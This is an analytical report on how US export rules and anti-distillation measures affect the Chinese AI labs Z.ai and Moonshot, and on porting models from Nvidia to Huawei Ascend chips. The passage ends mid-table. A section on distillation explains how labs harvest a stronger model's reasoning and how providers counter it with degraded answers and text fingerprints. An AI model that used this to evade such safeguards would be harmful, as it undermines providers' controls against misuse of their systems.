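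One of Reuters's sources said that a US rule about foreign data centres could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027. That is odd, because the rule should not delay the model if Z.ai could train it entirely in its own data centre.

Z.ai may have been renting Nvidia chips abroad for part of the work, which its place on the Entity List did not prevent. Or too few of the chips in its own data centre may have been running, or running well enough, for a model of this size. The rule could also hurt Z.ai indirectly, because bigger companies that lose their foreign capacity will compete for computing at home. Tencent alone had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by AI钦天监. None of the reports establishes which of these explanations are correct. But if the source is right, Z.ai still depended on Nvidia in November despite having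 its own data centre.

### Distillation or computing?

The rule cannot be the main reason Z.ai missed November. BIS announced it only on the 16th, when a model due that month should already have been through most of its training, and existing rentals could continue until February. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing distillation much more aggressively in September, which fits the timing better. One of Reuters's sources said the delay was partly due to these safeguards, which 陳 said were becoming "more and more effective".

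To distil a model, a lab sends it many questions and trains its own model on the replies. The lab gets worked examples of difficult tasks without paying experts to write them or having its own model find the solutions by trial and error. Replies that include the stronger model's reasoning are especially useful because the lab's model can learn the steps as well as the result. OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract this reasoning.

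Chinese researchers described two of the defences to The Information. They said that OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models give weaker answers to accounts that look suspicious, and put a statistical fingerprint into their text. Such a fingerprint is typically a slight bias in word choice that readers do not notice but software can detect. A lab that trains on the text risks passing the bias on to its own model, where the American company might find it.

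Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns. It named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies behind the campaigns, and tied more than 23 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies, and although it can count the exchanges, it has to infer how they used the answers.

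Moonshot rejected the charge in July, telling Chinese media that K3's performance came from its own improvements to the model's architecture. In November, a person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Both statements could be true, because the denial was about the source of K3's performance and the later report is about what Moonshot did afterwards. Still, the later report implies that Moonshot had already been distilling, since safeguards against distillation would not otherwise have slowed its work.

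The switch to Google and Meta also suggests that this cause of delay may be easier to get around than the chip shortage. Moonshot can switch to learning from a different model within days, as long as another good one remains available to it.

One rough estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese labs comes from researchers at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In October, before the rule, they put the best Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones and thought the gap could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. The estimate comes from an internal discussion that The Information learned about, not a study, but it considers the loss of distillation separately from the new limits on computing.

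The two causes make each other worse. A lab that can no longer copy good answers has to produce its own through reinforcement learning, which takes more computing power, and both labs were short of that even before November. After Z.ai released its earlier model GLM-5, demand used up almost all of the company's computing reserves in about a week, and Z.ai had to temporarily stop selling its Coding Plan.

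### How long the delays could be

Reuters's source expected the limits on computing to delay Z.ai's release of GLM-5.5 from the original target of November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A first-quarter release would be one to five months late, depending on the exact dates.

Moonshot may take longer to release Kimi K4 than it took for earlier models. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, and another six-month interval would put K4 in January 2027. Reuters's sources thought the interval could grow to twelve months or more, which would put K4 around mid-2027 or later. They did not believe that computing power inside China could fill the gap.

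This forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its foreign computing, which had not happened by late November. Existing contracts can run until 17 February without a licence, rentals below the threshold remain legal, and BIS may approve some applications. K4 would also probably have needed more time even without the rule. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that as early as July, Moonshot was planning a model significantly larger than K3 and looking for more Blackwell chips to build it. If K4 comes out in mid-2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the wait the rule caused.

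### The claims by lab

| Lab | Claim | Status | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Used rented Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3 | Done | Press report (The Information) |
| Moonshot | Offers K3 through Amazon's cloud | Done | Company confirmation |
| Moonshot | Dropped the $150 million Indonesian deal | Done | Press report with two sources (The Information) |
| Moonshot | Distils Google and Meta models | Under way | Unnamed source (Reuters) |
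| Moonshot | Seeks Nvidia capacity in Europe | Under way | Press report (CNBC) and unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Moonshot | Will approach Chinese chipmakers about training | Planned | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Moonshot | Will release Kimi K4, around mid-2027 if it loses all foreign computing | Planned | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| Moonshot | Acquired GB300 servers and used GB300s in Thailand | Disputed | US official; Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation |
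| Moonshot | Owes K3's performance to distillation | Disputed | US official's accusation; company denial |
| Moonshot | Rented 32 B300 servers in Qingyang | Disputed | Documents seen by Bloomberg; company denial |
| Z.ai | Released GLM-5.4 | Done | Product on sale |
| Z.ai | Built a 1-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips | Done, but only partly in operation in July | Unnamed source (Bloomberg) |
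| Z.ai | Is still training GLM-5.5 after missing November | Under way | Unnamed sources (Reuters); continued training is an inference |
| Z.ai | Will release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, or in 2027 if computing limits delay it | Planned | Unnamed sources (Reuters) |

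## Which of the two labs' workloads already run on Chinese chips?

Models from both labs run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and anyone with enough of the chips can download the software to run them. Z.ai also says that it serves one model to customers entirely on Chinese chips, whose maker it has not named, and that it trained an image generator on Huawei chips. Neither lab has shown that it trained a large language model on Chinese chips, which is much harder.

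### Getting a model to run

Z.ai took the first step in August 2025, when it announced that GLM was compatible with Ascend processors and with Kirin, Huawei's chips for phones and laptops. Verdict reported that Z.ai also planned to use CANN to fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's cloud. Huawei had recently announced that it would publish CANN's source code, which would let companies like Z.ai modify the software.

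A model is compatible with a chip if the chip can load it and produce the right answers, even if the model runs slowly or its developer doesn't use the chip to serve its own customers.

Z.ai had done much more by February 2026, when it released GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes adapting the model to chips from seven Chinese companies: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. It gives details only for Huawei's Atlas 800T A3, a server with eight 910Cs and 1,024 GB of memory in total.

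At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 would take up 744 GB of the 1,024 GB of memory and leave 280 GB for users' caches. Z.ai compressed the experts, which make up most of the model, to four bits per parameter and kept the rest at eight. This shrinks the model to less than 400 GB and more than doubles the room for caches. The engineers also wrote new kernels for the chip, including one that combines 13 small operations.

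The engineers conclude that one Chinese server performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of handling long texts. The comparison is hard to interpret. Read literally, it equates the server's eight 910Cs with two GPUs, which would be a weak result, and the engineers name neither the GPU nor the test.

Kimi K3 reached Ascend chips by a different route. Moonshot published K3's weights, the trained parameters that others need to run the model, on 27 July 2026. Huawei announced Day 0 support the next day, according to IT之家's *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署* (2026). Day 0 support is a statement by a chipmaker or cloud company that a model runs on its hardware from the day of release. Such statements are now routine in China. When SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B in November, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it the same day, according to Chen's *Chinese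 chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

The work behind these statements can be considerable, especially for a model as unusual as K3. The chipmaker Moore Threads gave a fairly full account of its work, reported in IT之家's *摩尔线程宣布完成Kimi K3适配* (2026). Its engineers first had to get the weights into a form their chip could use. Moonshot published them in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so the engineers wrote software that converts them layer by layer while the model loads.

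They also needed kernels for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the mechanism that 69 of K3's 93 layers use to draw on earlier text. Prefill and decode required separate work. The engineers kept a correct version as a baseline, which helps catch the subtle errors that a faster kernel can easily introduce.

KDA also changes how the cache works. A conventional layer adds an entry to the cache for every token, so two conversations that begin with the same text can share the entries for that text. A KDA layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and overwrites it as new tokens arrive, so the summary from the end of one conversation can't be reused for another that shares only its beginning. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) also describes this difficulty. The serving software therefore has to save copies of the summary along the way and track which text each copy covers.

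The last job was communication between chips. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the experts are spread over many chips, so the chips have to send each token to the right experts and collect the results thousands of times a second.

Huawei made the Ascend announcement, and IT之家 does not mention any role for Moonshot. Within a couple of days, other companies made similar announcements about their own hardware. 第一财经's *海光DCU适配Kimi K3* (2026) reports one by Hygon, and DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports one by Alibaba Cloud.

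Moonshot's engineers helped with K3's launch, but mostly on software that the chipmakers share or that Nvidia supports. They worked with Nvidia on SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and on Miles, a tool for reinforcement learning. They also gave vLLM, another serving program, the code for reusing KDA's summaries (vLLM, 2026). Huawei's support relies on SGLang and on a version of vLLM for Ascend, so Moonshot may have helped Huawei indirectly.

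vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi K3*, a public set of instructions for running K3 on Ascend, uses four Atlas 800 A3 servers, which together contain 32 910Cs and 4,096 GB of memory. It uses a 1.49 TB converted version of Moonshot's weights from another publisher, Eco-Tech, because the 910C does not support 4-bit floating-point arithmetic and needs weights that it can use in 8-bit calculations. Huawei says that the 950 can use Moonshot's format directly. The instructions also require a development build of the software, which is normal for a new model but not what most companies would want for paying customers.

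K3's predecessor, K2.6, also has such instructions. It fits on a single Atlas 800 A3, according to vLLM-Ascend's *Kimi K2.6*.

The American chipmaker AMD also announced release-day support for K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, but said that peak performance was not the goal (AMD, 2026). The same caution applies to Huawei's announcement, which shows that K3 runs on Ascend chips but not how many users those chips can serve or at what cost.

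### Serving customers

Z.ai has gone beyond such demonstrations with GLM-5.3-Flash, which it released on 26 August 2026. For about a week before that, it offered the model under the name Ox Alpha, without identifying itself as the developer, on OpenRouter and OpenCode, two services that give programmers access to models from many companies. Z.ai then said that it had made the model and that Chinese chips had handled all its traffic.

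Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3-Flash* describes how the company did this. The system divides the work among three pools of chips. If a programmer sends a screenshot of a website and asks the model to rebuild it, the first pool encodes the image, turning it into numbers that the language model can process alongside text. The second runs prefill on the encoded image and the written instructions, and the third decodes the answer.

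If the same chips did all of this, a long prompt from one user could delay answers already in progress for other users. *GLM-5* describes this problem and reports separating prefill from decode during reinforcement learning. Separate pools also make it easier to match chips to demand. If users send more screenshots, Z.ai can add chips for encoding without adding any for decode. However, separate pools add traffic, because the second pool has to send the cache to the third, and the cache for a long conversation can be large. This is probably one reason why Z.ai emphasises the fast links between its chips.

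Z.ai considers memory capacity and bandwidth the chips' main limits, particularly because the model accepts up to a million tokens at once. The model's design helps with this, as only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters are active. Many of its layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens, much as K3's do, and the others use only the most relevant earlier tokens. Z.ai calculates that the model's cache is 4.4 times smaller than that of the larger GLM-5.3.

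Compression saves more. Z.ai stores the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, which cuts the model's size from 640 GB to about 320 GB and the active parameters the chips read for each new token from 36 GB to 18 GB. The cache mixes 8-bit and 16-bit formats. Z.ai does not explain which parts use which, but engineers usually keep 16 bits for the values where rounding errors do the most damage.

The system also makes the chips do extra arithmetic when this lets them read less from memory. The extra arithmetic adds little time during decode, when the arithmetic units are mostly idle. For some layers, Z.ai splits the weights among the chips in a server so that each chip reads only its own share. This reduces the load on memory but increases the traffic between chips.

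An AI agent running on GLM-5.3 helped Z.ai's engineers write and optimise kernels and find what was slowing the system down. Such help could matter a lot to a lab that leaves Nvidia, since far fewer people know how to program Chinese chips than Nvidia's. Z.ai does not say which kernels the agent wrote or how much time it saved.

Z.ai reports that the finished system performed three times as well as its first version on the same hardware, though that figure depends on how poorly the first version performed. It also claims that efficiency and cost per token were comparable to those of "mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". This claim can't be checked from what Z.ai has published, which doesn't name the Nvidia chip or give any figures for throughput or power. Alderson points out in *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* that nobody has independently verified it.

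**Z.ai did not name the maker of the chips either.** According to 龙 in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上*, the Chinese news outlet LatePost reported that they might come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, and Z.ai declined to comment. Alderson says he is assuming that they were Huawei's, because no other Chinese company could plausibly supply so many.

The technical details do not show which chip Z.ai used in the test. Z.ai used FP8 for part of the cache, and the 910C has no native support for FP8. That might mean it used Huawei's newer 950 or Moore Threads' S5000, which supports the format. But a chip can store numbers in FP8 and convert them before doing arithmetic, so Z.ai could still have used the 910C. vLLM-Ascend's *GLM5.3 Flash* gives public instructions for running the model on Ascend, with prefill and decode on separate machines. The instructions show that Ascend chips can run the model, but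 they do not show that Z.ai used them during the test.

The number of chips is uncertain too. Z.ai gives the number as "tens of thousands" in its documentation, while *10万张国产卡撑起智谱新模型线上流量* (吕, 2026) reports that the company confirmed 100,000. The larger number may include chips that were available but not in use. It is physically plausible, since the data centre that Z.ai reportedly completed in July is big enough. Alderson puts the 910C's power consumption at about 600 watts, so 100,000 chips would draw about 60 megawatts, or 6 per cent of the site's full capacity, before counting cooling and other equipment. No source says that the test took place there.

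Z.ai put the traffic during the test at 62 trillion tokens, which is about 1,000 tokens a second per chip when spread over a week and 100,000 chips. The chips wrote answers more slowly than that, because the total includes prompts. Programming tools tend to resend the whole conversation with each request, so most of the tokens were probably prompt text, much of it already in the cache.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher figure of 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 龙. This cannot be the test's daily average, because it exceeds Z.ai's total for the entire period. 龙 also reports a total of more than 50 trillion tokens over five days, or about 10 trillion a day.

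According to 吕, Chinese chips continued to handle all of GLM-5.3-Flash's traffic when the model went on general release. If so, they were running a commercial service, not just a trial. Z.ai has made no such claim about its larger models. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5, both total and active, so it is considerably easier to serve.

There is no comparable evidence for Moonshot. Huawei's Day 0 announcement doesn't show that Moonshot runs K3 on Ascend chips, because Moonshot had already been offering the model to customers for ten days when it published the weights. During that time it must have used either some other arrangement or an earlier, private version of the Ascend software, and no source reports such a version. Moonshot's search for Nvidia clusters in Europe, mainly for inference, suggests that it still relied on Nvidia for at least part of its service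 in November. It could also be using Ascend chips, for example through a Chinese cloud company, but neither Moonshot nor Huawei has said so.

### Training

The clearest claim of training on Ascend chips is about GLM-Image, an image generator that Z.ai released in January 2026. Z.ai said it trained the model on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers using MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training models, according to Invezz's *China’s Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions*. Z.ai called it China's first state-of-the-art multimodal model (one that handles both text and images) to complete its training on domestic hardware.

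GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters. Its model card, *GLM-Image*, describes an autoregressive generator combined with a diffusion decoder. The 9-billion-parameter generator works like a language model, producing a sequence of tokens that describe the image's content and layout. The 7-billion-parameter decoder starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a detailed picture that matches those tokens. This division helps the model render written words correctly, which many image generators do badly.

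Z.ai built the generator by training GLM-4-9B, one of its existing language models, to produce image tokens. The claim about Huawei's chips may therefore not cover GLM-4-9B's earlier training.

*Refining Words in Pictures*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai also did not disclose how many chips it used or how much processing the training took. Without these figures, nobody can work out how efficient the chips were, how often they failed or what the run cost. Z.ai had reasons to publicise the result anyway. It had listed its shares less than a week earlier, and investors were enthusiastic about Chinese companies that could do without Nvidia.

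Training GLM-Image was also a small job compared with training a leading language model. Z.ai trained GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If Z.ai had trained all 16 billion parameters of GLM-Image on a trillion tokens, a generous assumption, it would have needed about 10²³ operations, or one seventieth as many. A small group of servers can do that without many of the problems that affect clusters of ten thousand chips.

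*GLM-5* does not name the chips that trained the larger model, but its account of reinforcement learning gives some clues. When the model processes a new token, it selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier ones. Z.ai's engineers tried CUDA kernels for this selection, but small differences from run to run ruined the training within a few steps, so they switched to a slower function that always gives the same result. CUDA is Nvidia's platform, so at least some of these experiments almost certainly ran on Nvidia chips. The engineers also used FP8 to generate the model's attempts at tasks, which makes the 910C an unlikely choice for that part of the work.

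Z.ai later said that it had trained GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, using only Ascend accelerators, according to Digital Today's *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia*. If this is true of the whole training process, it is far more important than GLM-Image, because Z.ai would already have trained a leading language model without Nvidia.

Without details of the training run, the claim is weak evidence. GLM-5.2 is likely a further-trained version of GLM-5, in which case "trained" might refer only to the later stages. The claim also fits poorly with the report that the November rule could delay GLM-5.5, unless Z.ai had enough Ascend chips for GLM-5.2 but not for a model four times the size.

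Chen cites GLM-5.3-Flash's test on 100,000 chips as an example of Chinese chips being used increasingly for training, but the test consisted only of inference. Z.ai's documentation describes the model's pre-training on 30 trillion tokens of text and images but doesn't name the chips used. Z.ai was keen to advertise the chips that served the model, so it would probably also have mentioned training the model on Chinese chips if it had done so.

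The serving system could still help with training by generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Z.ai could use Nvidia chips only for the parameter updates and run the rest on Chinese chips. This would be a sensible way to stretch a limited supply of Nvidia chips, but no source reports that Z.ai has done it.

For Moonshot, the only evidence of training on Chinese chips is Huawei's work on K3. Huawei reported in its Day 0 announcement that it had adapted the basic functions needed to train a version of K3 with fewer layers, on Atlas 800 A3 servers and the larger Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Engineers use shortened models to check that each kind of layer works and that the software calculates the parameter updates correctly. A shortened model needs much less memory and communication than the full one, and a brief test does not show how often a large cluster would fail over several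 weeks. Huawei did this work after Moonshot had finished training K3, and nothing suggests that Moonshot took part.

The table labels a result "shown" if outsiders can reproduce it with public software, and "claimed" if it depends on a company's statement or a press report. "Unknown" means there is no specific claim to assess.

| Workload | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Claimed on Ascend for GLM-Image and, according to a press report, for GLM-5.2; unknown for other recent models | Unknown; Huawei has adapted only a shortened K3 |
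| Post-training | Claimed on Ascend for the same two models, if "trained" covers every stage; GLM-5 probably used Nvidia chips | Unknown |
| Inference, getting the model to run | Shown on Ascend for GLM-5.3-Flash | Shown on Ascend for Kimi K2.6 and K3 |
| Inference for the lab's own customers | Claimed for GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips of an unnamed make; unknown for larger models | Unknown |

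## What software has to be rewritten to leave Nvidia?

A lab that moves a model from Nvidia chips to Ascend can keep most of the code that defines the model. It has to rewrite the kernels its engineers tuned for Nvidia, and replace or adapt most of the software between those two layers. Huawei supplies many of the replacements, and DeepSeek has recently published more. The hardest part is usually supporting whatever is new in the lab's own models, because nobody else has written Ascend kernels for it.

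### From the model down to the driver

Labs usually write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework. PyTorch breaks a model into standard operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and calls a kernel for each one. On Nvidia chips, these are CUDA kernels. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes how a Huawei add-on called torch_npu sends the same operations to kernels in CANN.

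A model built only from standard operations may need little more than a new device name in its code. But labs often call their own CUDA kernels directly for the slowest parts of a model, and those calls fail on Ascend until someone writes a replacement.

A serving framework groups requests from different users, manages their caches and divides the model among chips. Nvidia has its own, TensorRT-LLM, but many labs use the open-source vLLM or SGLang. Huawei offers a framework called MindIE and also supports the two open-source ones, so a lab that already uses one of them can keep it and add a plug-in. For training, Nvidia's Megatron-LM splits a model across thousands of chips, and Huawei's MindSpeed does the same on Ascend. A lab can also switch to MindSpore, as Z.ai did for GLM-Image, but MindSpore replaces PyTorch, so the lab has to rewrite the model code too.

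Compilers turn a model or a kernel into instructions for a particular chip. On Nvidia chips, a part of PyTorch called TorchInductor can generate new kernels while a program runs, for example by merging several small operations into one. Yu found no equivalent for inference on Ascend in July 2026. Kernels came from Huawei's library or had to be compiled beforehand, and anything they did not cover ran in a mode that launches operations one at a time.

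Both platforms can record the sequence of kernels a model needs and replay it, which saves the CPU time needed to launch each one separately. Nvidia calls this CUDA Graph and Huawei calls it ACL Graph. Both can also compile a whole model into a single file. The Ascend Tensor Compiler's .om files correspond to the .engine files of Nvidia's TensorRT, according to *From PyTorch to the NPU* (2026). A lab can't move such a file between platforms, but it can compile a new one from the original model.

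Kernels written in Triton, a Python-like language from OpenAI, are easier to move than CUDA kernels. Huawei has released a version for Ascend, Triton-Ascend, along with AscendNPU IR, the intermediate code that its BiSheng compiler is based on, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*. Triton-Ascend's *融合注意力(Fused Attention)* provides a full attention kernel in Triton and checks its results against Huawei's own kernel. Triton code can therefore give correct answers on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, although the settings that make it fast on one may make it slow on the other.

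A job that spans many chips also needs a communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL or Huawei's HCCL. PyTorch can use either, so a program that communicates only through PyTorch's standard functions needs few changes. The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 reports in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* that the two libraries still differ in their interfaces, in how their speed varies with message size, and in how they handle faults. It warns that a small mistake in adapting one communication step could ruin a training run without producing an error message.

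The driver and the runtime, the lowest layers of the software, load programs onto the chip and allocate its memory. Huawei supplies both, so a lab only has to change code that calls Nvidia's runtime directly, including its monitoring scripts.

| Layer | Nvidia | Ascend | Existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch with CUDA | PyTorch with torch_npu | Mostly carries over, except calls to custom CUDA kernels |
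| Serving framework | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM-Ascend, SGLang, MindIE | Needs a plug-in, and often patches for unusual models |
| Training framework | Megatron-LM | MindSpeed, or MindSpore in place of PyTorch | Needs an adapter; MindSpore requires a rewrite |
| Compiler | TorchInductor, Triton, TensorRT | CANN's graph compiler, Triton-Ascend, BiSheng | Needs recompiling; Triton code also needs retuning |
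| Kernels | CUDA and libraries such as cuBLAS | Ascend C and CANN's operator library | Huawei supplies standard kernels; labs must rewrite custom ones |
| Communication | NCCL | HCCL | Standard calls carry over; custom routines need rewriting |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, nvidia-smi | ACL, npu-smi | Huawei supplies both; direct calls and monitoring scripts need changes |

### How engineers program an Ascend chip

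An Nvidia GPU runs thousands of threads, which are copies of the same small program working on different numbers. *NeutronSparse* (2026) explains that the threads run in step in groups of 32. Each of the GPU's processors contains ordinary arithmetic units and, on recent chips, matrix units called Tensor Cores. According to *AscSpMM* (2026), the same threads can load the data, start a matrix multiplication and work on the result.

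Ascend chips use separate cores for these jobs. A cube core multiplies matrices. It can multiply two 16 × 16 blocks of numbers in every clock cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). A vector core handles most other arithmetic, such as adding two lists or finding the largest number in a row. Ascend chips usually have two vector cores for each cube core. For example, the 910B2, a version of the 910B, has 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, according to *ENEC* (2026).

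Each core runs its own stream of instructions and has its own local memory, which the programmer manages. A vector core in the 910B3 has a buffer of 192 kibibytes (KiB, 1,024 bytes each), according to *AscendFHE* (2026). Inputs, outputs and temporary results must all fit in it. The cube core has several smaller buffers for the two matrices and their product.

Separate transfer engines copy data between these buffers and the chip's main memory. They can work while the cores calculate, and different engines can run in parallel, according to *Ascend-SpMM* (2026). But the programmer has to decide when each copy starts and make the cores wait for the data they need. Without that wait, a core may read a buffer too early and calculate with old numbers.

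*CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an Ascend kernel as two programs. One runs on the server's ordinary processor and divides the data into tiles, and the other runs on the Ascend chip and schedules the calculations and transfers. Both affect speed, so engineers have to tune them together.

### Worked example: a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax

In the attention layers of a language model, the chip compares tokens with earlier ones. It multiplies a table of "queries" by a table of "keys" to get a score for each pair of tokens. A softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If *m* is the largest score in a row, the weight for score *sᵢ* is

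exp(*sᵢ* − *m*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ* − *m*).

For a row with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chip subtracts the largest score from each and takes the exponentials, which are 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The chip then multiplies the weights by a third table, the "values".

In a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each query or key is a list of 128 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the queries by the keys produces 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores, which take up 64 KiB at 32 bits each.

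On an Nvidia H100, a group of threads loads the queries and keys, and the Tensor Cores multiply them. The scores go into registers, the chip's fastest storage, where the same threads can calculate the softmax. The threads then pass the resulting weights back to the Tensor Cores, which multiply them by the values. FlashAttention, the best-known family of attention kernels, relies on being able to keep the scores on the processor throughout.

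The same calculation takes a longer route on a 910B or 910C:

1. Transfer engines copy the queries and keys into the cube core's buffers.
2. The cube core multiplies them. Each table contains 8 × 8 blocks, so this takes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 block multiplications, or at least 512 clock cycles.
3. The cube core writes the 64 KiB of scores to the chip's main memory and signals the two vector cores.
4. Each vector core copies half the rows, or 32 KiB, into its own buffer and calculates the softmax.
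5. The vector cores write the weights to main memory in 16 bits, 32 KiB in total, and signal the cube core, which reads them for the next multiplication.

The detour is needed because these chips have no direct path from the cube core to the vector cores. Huawei's earlier designs had one, according to *NeutronSparse*. The handover moves 192 KiB per tile (64 written and 64 read for the scores, then 32 and 32 for the weights). The tile's keys and values take up only 64 KiB, so the handover quadruples the total traffic. A cache shared by all the cores can absorb some of the extra traffic, but the GPU kernel avoids it.

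Translating the GPU kernel line by line would also leave the cube core idle during each softmax. A good Ascend kernel starts the cube core on the next tile while the vector cores work on the previous one. That requires extra buffers and a different order of operations, so engineers have to redesign the kernel.

The best tile size changes too. Larger tiles need fewer signals, but with 512 keys instead of 128, each vector core would receive 128 KiB of scores and produce 64 KiB of weights. That would fill its 192 KiB buffer, leaving no room for temporary results or for loading the next tile. With 256 keys, the scores and weights take up 96 KiB, or half the buffer. The programmer must also check that the tile fits the cube core's buffers and that neither kind of core waits long for the other.

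Long texts add another complication because the kernel processes one tile of keys at a time, so the largest score in a row isn't certain until the last tile. If the largest score so far rises from 3 to 5, the kernel has to multiply the results it has accumulated by exp(3 − 5), or about 0.14. This is quick on the GPU, where those results are nearby, but on Ascend they would have to pass through the vector cores again.

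*AMLA* (2025) describes an attention kernel for Ascend that replaces this multiplication with an integer addition. Computers store a floating-point number as a fraction and a power of two, so 12 is 1.5 × 2³. To divide it by four, the chip can subtract 2 from the exponent, which gives 1.5 × 2¹, or 3. With this and better overlap between data transfers and calculations, the kernel reached 86.8 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum speed. An engineer porting a CUDA kernel is unlikely to find this trick in the original, because GPUs need it much less.

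Sometimes it makes sense to change the model as well. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the architecture of a China Telecom model because Ascend chips are relatively weak at vector arithmetic. Together with improvements to the training system, this raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent.

The 950 generation also has a thread-based programming mode like Nvidia's, which should make some simple CUDA kernels easier to port. The hardware news site Wccftech considers CUDA-like programming a main reason for Chinese companies' interest in the 950PR. However, Huawei's own kernel generator, which Pan and colleagues describe, uses the thread-based mode for only one class of operations. For the rest, it uses a code generator specific to the 950, whereas code for the 910B also works on the 910C. Kernels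 that Z.ai wrote for the 910C may therefore need more work for the 950.

### One chip name, many versions

Tuning for the 950 is harder because chips with the same name can differ. In the SemiAnalysis article *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) examined a 950PR with 28 cube cores and 128 GiB of memory. To count its vector cores, they ran a growing number of small memory-reading tasks on it at once. Each read took about 182 nanoseconds with 56 tasks and 391 with 64, which suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and had to run the last eight tasks in a second round.

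Shan and Patel also timed each core as it read the same set of addresses. The results fell into two groups, which matched the package's two dies (pieces of silicon). A core's read speed therefore depends partly on where in memory the data sits.

Other versions of the 950PR and 950DT have different core counts, memory capacities and cache sizes, though some may exist only for testing or in simulation. Shan and Patel attribute the variety to manufacturing, because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Huawei sells the rest in lower-spec versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. The 910B also comes in at least four versions.

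If engineers tuned a kernel for the 56 vector cores by dividing its work into 56 equal pieces, eight pieces would have to wait for a second round on a version with 48 cores. The kernel would take about twice as long, although the chip has only 14 per cent fewer cores. The tiling program can avoid this by checking the number of cores and dividing the work accordingly, but engineers have to write the rules for this and test them on each version.

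Clusters that mix chip versions are a further problem. If the software gives every chip an equal share of a model, the slowest chips hold up the rest and those with the least memory limit the size of each share. A lab that buys from several production batches could group similar chips or write software that divides the model unequally. A lab that rents from a cloud provider may have less control over which versions it gets.

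### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek released a set of programming tools for Ascend on 30 September 2026. Each corresponds to a tool it had already published for Nvidia chips, according to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026).

The most general tool is TileLang, a language for writing kernels that began at Peking University. The programmer splits a calculation into tiles and specifies where to store each one, how to divide the work and how many stages of loading and calculation should overlap. The compiler then adds the transfers and signals. 雷峰网 reports that TileLang needs just over 30 lines for a matrix multiplication that usually takes more than 500 in CUDA.

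For Ascend, the compiler translates TileLang into Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level language for kernels. AscendNPU IR's documentation also describes a route through Huawei's intermediate code. PyAsc2's *Project overview* describes a similar tool, a Python layer that automatically adds signals and allocates the vector cores' buffers, but the programmer must fix the tile sizes before compiling.

TileLang would probably help Z.ai and Moonshot more than DeepSeek's finished kernels would, because it lets a lab write kernels for its own designs. Moonshot could use it for Kimi Delta Attention, for example. Moonshot would still have to write and tune the kernels, and if its current ones are in CUDA, it could reuse the method but not the code.

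DeepSeek published the Ascend versions of two of its libraries, DeepGEMM and DeepEP, in separate repositories, which suggests that much of the code differs. 雷峰网 overstates what DeepSeek has done when it presents TileLang as a way to run one set of code on every chip. TileLang's official Ascend support is for the 950, but the published work on running GLM-5 and Kimi K3 used the 910C.

The other tools are libraries of ready-made routines. The last column of the table is inferred from the designs of the two labs' models, because neither lab has said it uses the Ascend versions.

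| Library | What it does | Could the labs reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices | Both labs, for much of their models' arithmetic |
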